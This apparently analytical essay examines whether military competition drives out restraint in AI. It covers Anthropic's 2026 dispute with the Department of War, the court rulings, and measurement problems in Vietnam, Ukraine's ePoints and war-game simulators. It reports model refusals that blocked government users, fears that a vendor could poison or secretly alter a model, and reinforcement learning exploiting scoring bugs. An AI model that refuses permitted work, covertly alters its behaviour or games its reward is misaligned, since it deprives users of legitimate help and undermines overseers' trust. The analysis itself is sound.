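Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he said that AI made things possible that existing laws were not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The objection about reliability could lapse once models improve, but the surveillance objection is harder to reconcile with an "any lawful use" clause because Anthropic worried that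 the law allows too much.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, argued in a four-page memorandum that the limits restricted military operations beyond what the law requires and so gave a company an "operational veto". In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. *In Claude We Trust?*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, cites reports that this was the operation in Venezuela. According to Lin's order, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nothing in the record showed the company trying to stop it.

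Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei refused on February 26. He had offered several times to help the Department move to another vendor.

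### The designation and OpenAI's contract

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on March 4. The Department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

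The State Department, the Treasury and other agencies began cutting Anthropic off within days. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A consumer who dislikes a chatbot's rules can only stop using it, whereas Hegseth tried to make Anthropic's other customers leave as well. That makes restraint more expensive for any supplier that also wants to sell to defense contractors.

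OpenAI, which said it had the same red lines as Anthropic, agreed to a contract with the Department that same night. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, thinks OpenAI accepted wording that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless, and reports that a US official, Jeremy Lewin, confirmed this. As Mowshowitz interprets it, OpenAI considers anything that crosses its red lines to be illegal already, and lets the Department judge what is legal. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. If Mowshowitz is right, the two companies wanted to forbid much the same uses but differed over who would decide whether a use was forbidden.

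So one supplier's refusal did not keep the Department from buying a frontier model, even for a day. Anthropic still kept some bargaining power, which suggests that a government may tolerate a difficult supplier if its model is good enough. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Department, began deploying it, according to news reports.

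### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged everything else before Lin in San Francisco.

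The case before Lin covered Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors, and a designation under an older procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. Lin provisionally blocked all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27.

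Lin held that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary plotting sabotage. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But a deployed model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Department and its cloud providers test every new model before use. The government's lawyers dropped Michael's warning and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no evidence for that either. The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and nothing showed that he had. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors.

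Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Department free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

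The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act, which is worded more broadly than the older law and covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only by an adversary. The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an operation abroad. On free speech, the majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.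 It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

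Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws and measures. Together they let the Department keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build or run for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and a defense contractor can still use it for unrelated work. The courts do disagree about why the government acted. Lin saw its actions as punishment for criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a dispute over a contract term.

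On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The technology industry association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves other contractors less certain of their own position.

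The D.C. Circuit case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's provisional order of March 26, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

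### Restraint, obedience or criticism

On one reading, the state removed a supplier because of its restraint. The January memorandum ruled out models that came with usage limits, Anthropic kept two limits, and a company with more accommodating terms took over the work. On this reading, the state is selecting against restraint through its purchasing, and it would also drop the next company that insisted on the same limits. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) makes the related argument that society needs rules for military AI that do not leave principled companies to stand alone.

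Joel Thayer of AFPI, who supports the government's position, argues that officials who answer to the American people should define the terms of war, and that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. Amodei partly agreed, writing that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. On this view, the Department demanded obedience, which is compatible with a restrained army. A commander whose contract allows any lawful use can still order the convoys to avoid the hospital, and the law of armed conflict may require it.

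Thayer's argument is a good answer to the charge that the Pentagon wanted lawless AI, but it is less convincing as a case that nothing was lost. Because the state mostly judges the legality of its own military operations, the clause gave the state a decision that had been made outside it, whether or not anyone at the Pentagon wanted less restraint.

Lin's findings suggest a third reading, that the government mainly wanted to punish a critic. It had accepted the two limits for about two years, and no one in the record had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. If Lin is right, the designation reveals little about AI, since a government could punish a critical supplier of any product in the same way. The majority's account in Washington, that the contract term was the real issue, is better evidence that states select against restraint.

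Much of the case does not depend on which court is right about motive. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause on January 9, before Amodei published the essay and gave the interview that Lin discusses. Anthropic would probably have lost new contracts because of the clause even if it had said nothing in public. The attempt to cut the company off from other agencies and from contractors' civilian business is harder to explain without the public quarrel.

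### Contract terms and training

The dispute was mostly about what the Department could do with Claude, and much less about how Anthropic trains it. Suppose the convoy planner's maker had written a contract that banned using it to send convoys down the hospital street. An "any lawful use" clause would remove the ban without changing the planner. If the maker had instead trained the planner to avoid the street, the planner would still avoid it after both sides signed the clause, and the army would have to ask for a different planner.

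Some of what the government said and did pointed toward that second kind of demand. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* describes the threat to use the Defense Production Act as a plan to force Anthropic to train a Claude that would obey military orders, but Lin's account of the meeting mentions only making the company provide its services without the restrictions. In court, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. The refusals that Katsas cited came from restrictions built into the model. The one refusal that Lin's order describes in detail happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

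This evidence suggests that officials may come to see trained restraint as a defect, but it does not show the Department asking for a model trained on mission results. The government also did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Demanding a more obedient model is different from demanding an outcome-optimized one, since developers can train a model to follow orders by having it imitate people who follow them.

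The case is also a poor test of rivalry's effect. It involved one country and one administration, and the passages Lin quotes from Michael's memorandum are about controlling a supplier and do not mention a foreign competitor. The January memorandum does present military AI as a race against adversaries, but the United States was already competing hard with China in July 2025, when the same administration gave Anthropic its $200 million agreement with both limits in place. Rivalry may have made officials less patient, but it cannot by itself explain why they accepted the limits in July and rejected them a few months later.

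## Whether strategic results can be measured well enough to optimize

When Hegseth ordered officials to fund AI systems partly based on what they contribute to missions, he assumed that somebody could measure that contribution. The claim that rivalry favors outcome-optimized AI rests on the same assumption, which holds only if a state learns its results often enough to tell whether a system is better or just had good luck.

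### Tactical, operational and strategic results

Armed forces divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels, and results take longer to appear and are harder to observe at each higher level. An army usually learns within hours whether it destroyed a vehicle, a tactical result, but it may need weeks to learn whether it held a stretch of front, an operational one. Strategic results, such as deterring an enemy or ending a war on good terms, are rare and can take years, and sometimes nobody ever finds out whether they were achieved. The results of intelligence work can be placed on the same scale.

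| Level | Military result | Intelligence result | When the score arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | A drone destroys a truck | An analyst identifies the truck in a photograph | Hours |
| Operational | A corps holds a town | Analysts forecast which town the enemy will attack | Weeks |
| Strategic | A rival decides not to invade | Analysts judge correctly whether the rival meant to invade | Years, or never |

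Deterrence is especially hard to score because success means nothing happens. In the spring of 1973, Israel put its forces on alert because it feared an Egyptian attack, though Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had judged war unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. He may have been right, or the alert may have deterred Egypt. He made the same judgment that autumn, and Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6. A forecasting model trained on such results would have had a single example from that spring, quite possibly with the wrong label.

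### How much of a high score is real

Suppose an army tests many convoy planners. Let T be a planner's true value and S its test score, both measured from the average planner, and let e be the error in the test:

S = T + e

Assume that the error averages zero and is independent of the true value, and that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then

expected T, given S = S × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

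The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between planners. For normally distributed quantities, the best prediction of T from S is a straight line through zero with slope Cov(T, S) / Var(S). Because the error is independent of T, the covariance equals Var(T), and Var(S) equals Var(T) plus the variance of the error.

If the error variance is a quarter of the true variance, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 80 percent, so a planner that scores 20 points above the mean is expected to be 16 points better than the mean. If the error variance is nine times the true variance, the fraction is 1/10, and the same planner is expected to be 2 points better.

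Averaging a score over n independent trials divides the error variance by n. If the error variance starts at nine times the true variance, 36 trials would reduce it to a quarter of the true variance, raising the share of score variance that reflects real differences from 10 percent to 80. A busy drone unit can fly 36 attacks in a few days, but no state fights 36 comparable wars.

This model can represent wasted effort but not harm. Even when nine-tenths of a planner's lead is luck, the army that buys the top scorer still gets, on average, a slightly better planner than it would by drawing lots. The choice can do harm only if someone can raise the score in a way that sets back the goal. Suppose an ordinary convoy adds one point to the delivery score and one unit to the army's real strength. A convoy down the hospital street adds two points, because it is faster, but takes away one unit of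 strength, because local drivers stop working for the army. Ten ordinary convoys would then score 10 and add 10 units of strength, while ten convoys past the hospital would score 20 and take away 10 units. Measuring deliveries more precisely would not help, because it would only let the training procedure find the hospital street sooner.

### Body counts and hamlet grades in Vietnam

William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas could replace them. The war had few stable front lines, so captured ground was a poor measure of progress, and the army relied heavily on body counts. Units reported the dead they found after a fight and often added estimates of those they had not found. Some units counted the same body twice or included civilians.

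Commanders had strong reasons to report high body counts. Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general who became a professor, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general answered that brigade commanders were not hard to find. According to War Room, the Army War College's online journal, Kinnard sent a 60-item survey after the war to 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam. According to his obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), 61 percent said the body count, the key factor in measuring results, was grossly exaggerated.

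Rewarding high body counts in Vietnam caused a worse problem than false reports. As in the harmful case of the convoy example, killing villagers raised the body count while damaging the effort to win over the countryside. Between December 1968 and May 1969, during Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemies but captured only 748 weapons. The army's inspector general later estimated that the dead might have included 5,000 to 7,000 civilians. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, was known for pressing his officers for high body counts, and the army promoted him.

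The strategy would have failed even with an honest body count, because North Vietnam could limit its losses by choosing when to fight and would accept more losses than American planners expected. The generals also disagreed about what the count was supposed to achieve, and a proxy can't be close to a goal that the people using it can't state. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes his finding that almost 70 percent of the generals were uncertain of the war's objectives.

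The US mission also tried to measure something closer to the goal. From January 1967, under the Hamlet Evaluation System, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet monthly from A (best) to E, using a list of military, political, economic and social indicators. Computers in Saigon combined the grades. That summer the army had a contractor test the system in the field, and *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) compared the grades of advisers in 40 districts with the views of other observers, including villagers interviewed by students from Saigon University.

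They found the grades reasonably reliable for security trends but less clearly so for economic and political development. Reliability here meant only that different observers agreed. Without an independent standard of truth, no one could prove whether the grades measured pacification, the government's effort to win control and support in the countryside. Advisers complained that the form gave them no way to record whether people were loyal to the government. It mostly graded what the government did, so a good Catholic school counted for little. Some advisers gave a hamlet an E for health because no mobile medical team had visited, although a good government clinic was a short ride away. These advisers had misread the instructions, but computers in Saigon would have added up their grades with the rest.

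The study found no evidence that advisers were inflating their grades, perhaps because the stakes were low. Most headquarters used the grades only to prepare briefings, whereas a brigade commander could lose his career over his body count. Pool and colleagues recognized that raising the stakes was risky. They wanted commanders to give the system more attention without seeming to demand progress, and they advised the army to judge advisers on candor and accuracy.

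By the early 1970s, the American Hamlet Evaluation System rated more than nine-tenths of South Vietnam's people as living in relatively secure hamlets. In 1975, North Vietnam conquered the country with regular divisions and tanks. The ratings may have been roughly right about the hamlets, but they were not a reliable guide to how the war would end.

More data did not solve the problem. The US Army in Vietnam produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day, according to HistoryNet's account of a book by the historian Gregory Daddis, who concludes that the Army left without being able to measure objectively whether it had succeeded. In Afghanistan, an American official told interviewers that officials had tried measuring trained troops, violence and controlled territory, and that none of these gave an accurate picture. War on the Rocks' *The Pitfalls and Possibilities of the Measurement Revolution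 for National Security* adds that leaders often interpreted the numbers to fit the message they wanted to send, which means that the people who were supposed to use the measures were also distorting them.

### Ukraine's points for filmed strikes

Drones now film much of what they attack, which removes some of the guesswork that made the body count unreliable. Ukraine has built a system that uses this footage to distribute weapons. The system, officially called Army of Drones Bonus and usually known as ePoints, began as a pilot in August 2024.

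To earn points, a crew normally needs two videos, one from the attacking drone as it closes in and one from a second drone that shows the result. The unit uploads them to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software. Analysts in Kyiv check each claim and decide whether the target was merely hit or destroyed, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The unit then spends its points in Brave1 Market, an online store where manufacturers sell drones, ground robots and jamming equipment, and the government pays for the purchases.

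In 2025 a Vampire heavy bomber drone cost 43 points. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values the 1.7 million points that National Guard units had accumulated by November 2026 at $195 million, or about $115 a point. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* puts the reward for killing a soldier at 12 points in May 2026. At $115 a point, the reward for one confirmed kill would buy roughly $1,400 of equipment.

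In April 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that the front had received more than 181,000 items through the program since January, and that nearly 95 percent of drone units had joined (*Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied*, 2026). In *What do front-line units pick most*, Mukhina (2026) put total orders by November at over $2 billion and the delivery time for items in stock at about eight days. These deliveries are in addition to the ordinary state supply.

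Officials change the rewards often and now keep the full table secret, so any published value is good only for its date.

| Date | Reported reward |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Up to 50 points for a rocket launcher, 40 for a destroyed tank, 20 for a damaged one, 6 for a dead soldier (previously 2), and ten times as much for a captured soldier as for a dead one |
| September 2025 | Double the earlier reward for striking soldiers |
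| April 2026 | Twice as much for a drone operator as for an infantryman |
| May 2026 | 12 points for a dead soldier and 8 for a wounded one |
| December 2026 | Five times as much for a jet-powered attack drone as for an ordinary Shahed-type drone |

Published figures also conflict. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) gives 12 points for an infantryman as early as June 2025, a month before the BBC reported six. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports the latest change to the points.

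Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the program as digital minister and was then defense minister until July 2026, said that raising the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six had doubled the number killed in one month (Euromaidan Press, *Politico: Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*). The claim is plausible, but Fedorov was promoting his own program and did not compare these results with those of units whose rewards stayed the same. Russia was sending more small groups of infantry forward during 2025, which gave drone crews more people to attack. Crews may also have filmed kills they would previously have left unrecorded. The government could have separated these effects by raising the reward in half the brigades first.

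Ukrainian units can earn points for reconnaissance, carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded as well as for killing, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* explains. By January 2026, evacuating wounded comrades with a ground robot earned more points than hitting an infantry position, according to Al-Majdalani's *Gamified War in Ukraine* (2026). Taking prisoners earns many points because Ukraine can exchange them for its own. A points system can therefore reward sparing someone's life, if an official decides how many points that earns and a camera can confirm it.

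### Gaming and the state of the front

Al-Majdalani expects ePoints to run into Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Some independent evidence suggests that it has. The journalist Yurii Butusov, in *Destruction rating*, investigated a brigade whose claims for December 2024 exceeded those of Ukraine's most famous drone units. Its database entries included individual soldiers whose deaths were counted several times, two four-man assault groups whose deaths the videos did not show, and an undamaged armored vehicle. Butusov still thought the brigade had done outstanding work. Officials deducted 300 points and let neighboring units check each other's claims. Butusov had proposed a rating of this kind himself, so he had no reason to exaggerate its faults.

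Better checking can catch false claims like these, but it does less about real strikes that don't help. One soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles that were already out of action. When hits on tanks and armored vehicles earned far more than hits on soldiers, some crews chased vehicles while infantry came dangerously close to Ukrainian positions, Shevko reports. Some units kept intelligence from their neighbors or moved drones away from quiet sectors. Crews that struck far behind the Russian lines, where no second drone could film, earned nothing. A Ukrainian colonel, Yuriy Fedorenko, blames a minority of selfish commanders for the bad behavior and says most units cooperate. Nobody has published a rate of gaming that would show how small that minority is.

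The errors in these scores also build on each other, whereas the formula treats errors as independent. A unit with plenty of drones destroys more, earns more points and uses them to get still more drones. A poorly supplied unit with better pilots may never catch up, however long the program runs, because repeated scoring reinforces the other unit's advantage instead of averaging it out.

There is little evidence about how the program affects civilians. Two US Army lawyers argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that video of every rewarded strike could deter war crimes and help investigators. They also warn that a unit might leave out footage of a doubtful strike, or attack on incomplete information to earn points. They base their argument on the program's design and give no count of civilian deaths before and after it began.

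The link to operational results is easier to examine. *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* (Mills, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces filmed hits on nearly 820,000 Russian targets in 2025. Russia took 4,336 square kilometers of Ukrainian land that year, less than one percent of the country, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a large charity that equips the army, asked why Ukraine was losing towns if its units had become so efficient. In dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints, we are creating a kind of "financial pyramid"*, he answered that nobody earned points for holding Pokrovsk, a city that Russia was then trying to surround. He complained that priorities now came from the points table instead of the commander on the spot.

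Deynega's question does not show that the program failed, because Ukraine might have lost more ground without it. By May 2026 the Russian offensive had slowed, and Ukraine had stopped it in several places. Analysts interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) partly credited Ukraine's strikes. Michael Kofman said Russia could not build up reserves at its current rate of losses, but also that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. Franz-Stefan Gady did not expect Russia to run out of men. President Zelensky had said in January that about 50,000 Russian losses a month would exceed the reinforcements Russia could send, much as Westmoreland had hoped to inflict losses faster than the enemy could replace them.

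Even at the tactical level, the same number of hits has not always meant the same number of casualties. In March 2026 the Ministry of Defence counted 151,200 hits and 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded. At that ratio, the more than two million hits it had counted by mid-November would imply about 467,000 casualties, but *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) gives just over 320,000. Crews may have been shooting down more drones and burning more trucks, but the total does not show whether that was a better or worse use of their time.

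Ukraine's commanders have dealt with this by changing the rewards. In 2025 General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, led monthly meetings with leading drone commanders, and an argument at one of them led to a higher reward for hitting Russian infantry. Russia's best drone organization, Rubicon, has meanwhile concentrated on Ukrainian drone crews and supply lines farther behind the front, according to FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). An officer quoted by Shevko had complained in June 2025 that Ukraine was rewarding the deaths of cannon fodder and neglecting drone operators, and in April 2026 the ministry doubled the reward for hitting drone operators relative to infantry. People had to watch the battle to make these corrections, because they could not have worked them out from the scores.

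### Simulators and war games

Real wars produce so few results that armies also score plans in simulators, where a training run can simulate thirty years of convoys overnight. A developer writes a program that models the terrain, the range and accuracy of each weapon, and the enemy's behavior. The planner proposes moves, the program computes the outcome, and a scoring rule converts the final position into a number.

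Training in simulation works best where physics decides the result, as it largely does in simulated air combat. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone called Swift in simulation, after using flight data to correct the simulator where it differed from the real drone. Swift then won most of its races against three human champions. An enemy government's decisions are much harder to simulate. A developer can't repeatedly blockade a country to learn how it would respond, so the developer has to assume a response. A high score then partly reflects how well the plan fits that assumption.

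Picking the plan with the highest score makes a rare scoring error likely to decide the choice. Suppose a simulator scores 10,000 plans perfectly except for ten, which trigger a bug that adds 50 points. The plans' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A plan picked at random has a one in a thousand chance of being among the ten, but the top-scoring plan will almost always be one of them, because the best correctly scored plan will score about 38 points above average and the best of the ten about 65. The chosen plan's true value is only about 15 points above average, less than half the gain from the best correctly scored plan. The formula for independent, normally distributed error doesn't predict this, because huge errors are vanishingly rare under a normal distribution. Reinforcement learning tends to find such bugs even faster, because each round builds on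 the plans that scored best.

In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game with elaborate rules for building warships. Over many simulated battles, he and the program arrived at a swarm of slow, heavily armored ships with large numbers of small weapons, and they won. The organizers changed the rules for the next year, and Lenat won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest. The fleets did very well under the game's rules, but no navy could have used them.

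The people running a war game sometimes cannot tell a flaw in the simulator from a real discovery. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank much of the simulated US fleet with missiles and small boats. The organizers refloated the ships and continued. Their defenders said Van Riper had benefited from quirks of the simulation, while he said he had exposed a real weakness, and only a war could have shown who was right.

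Developers can reduce the problem by varying the simulator's assumptions, so that a plan has to work under many of them, and by testing the best plans against human opponents or in live exercises. Combat records also help. Ukraine's archive of strikes could make a simulated drone attack much more accurate, but there is no comparable archive of governments deciding to make peace.

### The level at which competition can select

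Competition can select strongly for tactical results. A Ukrainian unit sees within days whether a new drone hits its targets, and it spends its next points on the model that worked. Manufacturers see which models sell, and the state uses the same records to decide which technology to buy in bulk. Since March 2026, units have also earned extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems. The process rewards a drone's success whether it comes from a good pilot or from software, and the software is improving. Averre reports that the team behind DELTA has about five million labeled battlefield images for training target-recognition systems and has agreed to let Britain and Denmark train theirs on the same platform.

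A model that learns to recognize tanks from labeled images is learning to match people's labels, which falls some way short of full outcome optimization. But a developer could also use the verified strikes as rewards, because the archive links what a drone did to the value analysts in Kyiv assigned it.

Selection based on operational results is possible, but it is slower and depends on human judgment. An army has at most a few dozen corps to compare, they face different enemies on different ground, and the enemy adapts within months. Someone also has to decide how many dead infantrymen a lost town is worth. As long as officers like those in Syrskyi's meetings keep revising how much each result counts, their judgment keeps the tactical score tied to what happens at the front. A state would lose that connection if it gave the job to a system it had trained on the same score.

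War does select on strategic results, and a defeated country may never recover. But the result also depends on the country's population, allies, geography and leaders. If AI planners were judged by who won, the variance due to these other factors would probably be more than nine times the variance due to the planners' quality. Rivalry can therefore favor interceptors, target recognition and software that breaks into enemy networks because they work, but it has no similar way to favor systems that are good at deterring enemies or ending wars.

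States may still buy campaign planners because they score well in war games. Vietnam suggests that an army can keep using a measure it knows is bad. Kinnard surveyed generals who had commanded the units that supplied the body count, and most of them thought it was grossly exaggerated.

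## What restraint costs and what it earns in conflict

Rivalry between states will drive out restraint in AI only if restraint worsens the results that states can measure. Experiments with AI in simulated conflicts mostly indicate that it does in short contests with a fixed score. Restraint does better when the same parties will meet again, or when escalation could ruin both.

### Restraint, obedience and reliability

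The convoy planner could show restraint in four ways. It could follow a norm by keeping trucks off the hospital street even if the law allows them there. It could obey a law by refusing to hide ammunition in ambulances. It could pause when unsure and ask an officer to check whether the people crowding a bridge are soldiers or refugees. And it could return the enemy's restraint by keeping ammunition off a market road for as long as the enemy doesn't shell it.

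Avoiding the hospital street adds a few minutes to every trip. Hesitating takes time only in doubtful cases, and it saves trucks when the doubt is justified. The arrangement over the market road has very little downside while it lasts, but a planner that trusted the enemy too long could lose whatever was on the road.

Armed forces value obedience and reliability, which people easily mistake for restraint. An obedient planner sends trucks past the hospital if the commander orders it to, while a restrained one might refuse. A reliable planner works correctly every time, even if its routes harm the patients. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes two failures of reliability in the Patriot air defense system. In 1991 a timing error stopped a battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down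 a British and an American jet, killing three allied service members. Waiting longer to fire might have saved the crews in 2003, but more restraint would not have helped in 1991, when the battery needed to fire.

### Petrov's false alarm

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

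Petrov doubted the warning because five missiles were far too few for an American first strike, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. But he was not certain, and he later put the odds that the warning was real at about even. He also thought that colleagues with a purely military education would have passed it on. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log.

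So obedience would have produced the wrong report. A more reliable warning system would have prevented the alarm, but no system is perfect, and somebody has to decide what to do when it may have failed. It is less clear that Petrov showed restraint rather than good judgment, because a program trained only to tell real launches from false ones might have detected the same signs.

How such a program acted on its doubt would depend on how its designers scored mistakes. Suppose they counted a missed attack as 100 times worse than a false alarm. If p is the probability that the attack is real, staying silent has an expected penalty of 100p, and reporting has one of 1 − p. Reporting is better whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. At even odds, the program would stay silent only if its designers had counted a false alarm as at least as bad as a missed attack. A military that fears a surprise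 attack is unlikely to score mistakes that way. Petrov's decision counts as restraint because his silence at even odds implies that he did, or nearly so.

Petrov did not control any missiles, and Soviet leaders might have waited for radar to confirm an attack. His decision may therefore have prevented less than people often assume.

### Dogfights and training rules

Air combat is a simple case in which restraint seems to be a disadvantage. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other companies' agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Heron had trained it by reinforcement learning.

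The agent flew straight at its opponent while firing its gun and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The agent lost one bout if it collided in the simulator, but a real collision could kill two pilots.

The agent had other advantages, including perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, which is never available in a real fight (Aviation Today, 2020). No version of the agent that kept to the 500-foot rule competed, so nobody can say how much of the 5–0 margin came from breaking the rule.

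Developers had to build in the rules once the agents flew real aircraft. Starting in December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force let successors of these agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. Over 21 test flights, developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Officials did not say who won, but they said that the software had broken none of the training rules and that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

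These rules protect an air force's own crews and aircraft, so it has a selfish reason to keep them. It would have less reason to impose them on cheap uncrewed aircraft in a war. How much a rule hurts combat performance also depends on the weapons. In 2025, software from the German company Helsing flew a Saab Gripen E in practice engagements at long range, where a ban on coming within 500 feet is no disadvantage.

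### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

AI is spreading faster in targeting and planning than in aircraft. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that the US military can soon put AI into many physical autonomous systems, but reports that Palantir's Maven software sped up targeting in Iran, where American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven recently gained frontier language models, so how such models behave in a crisis matters even if they only give advice.

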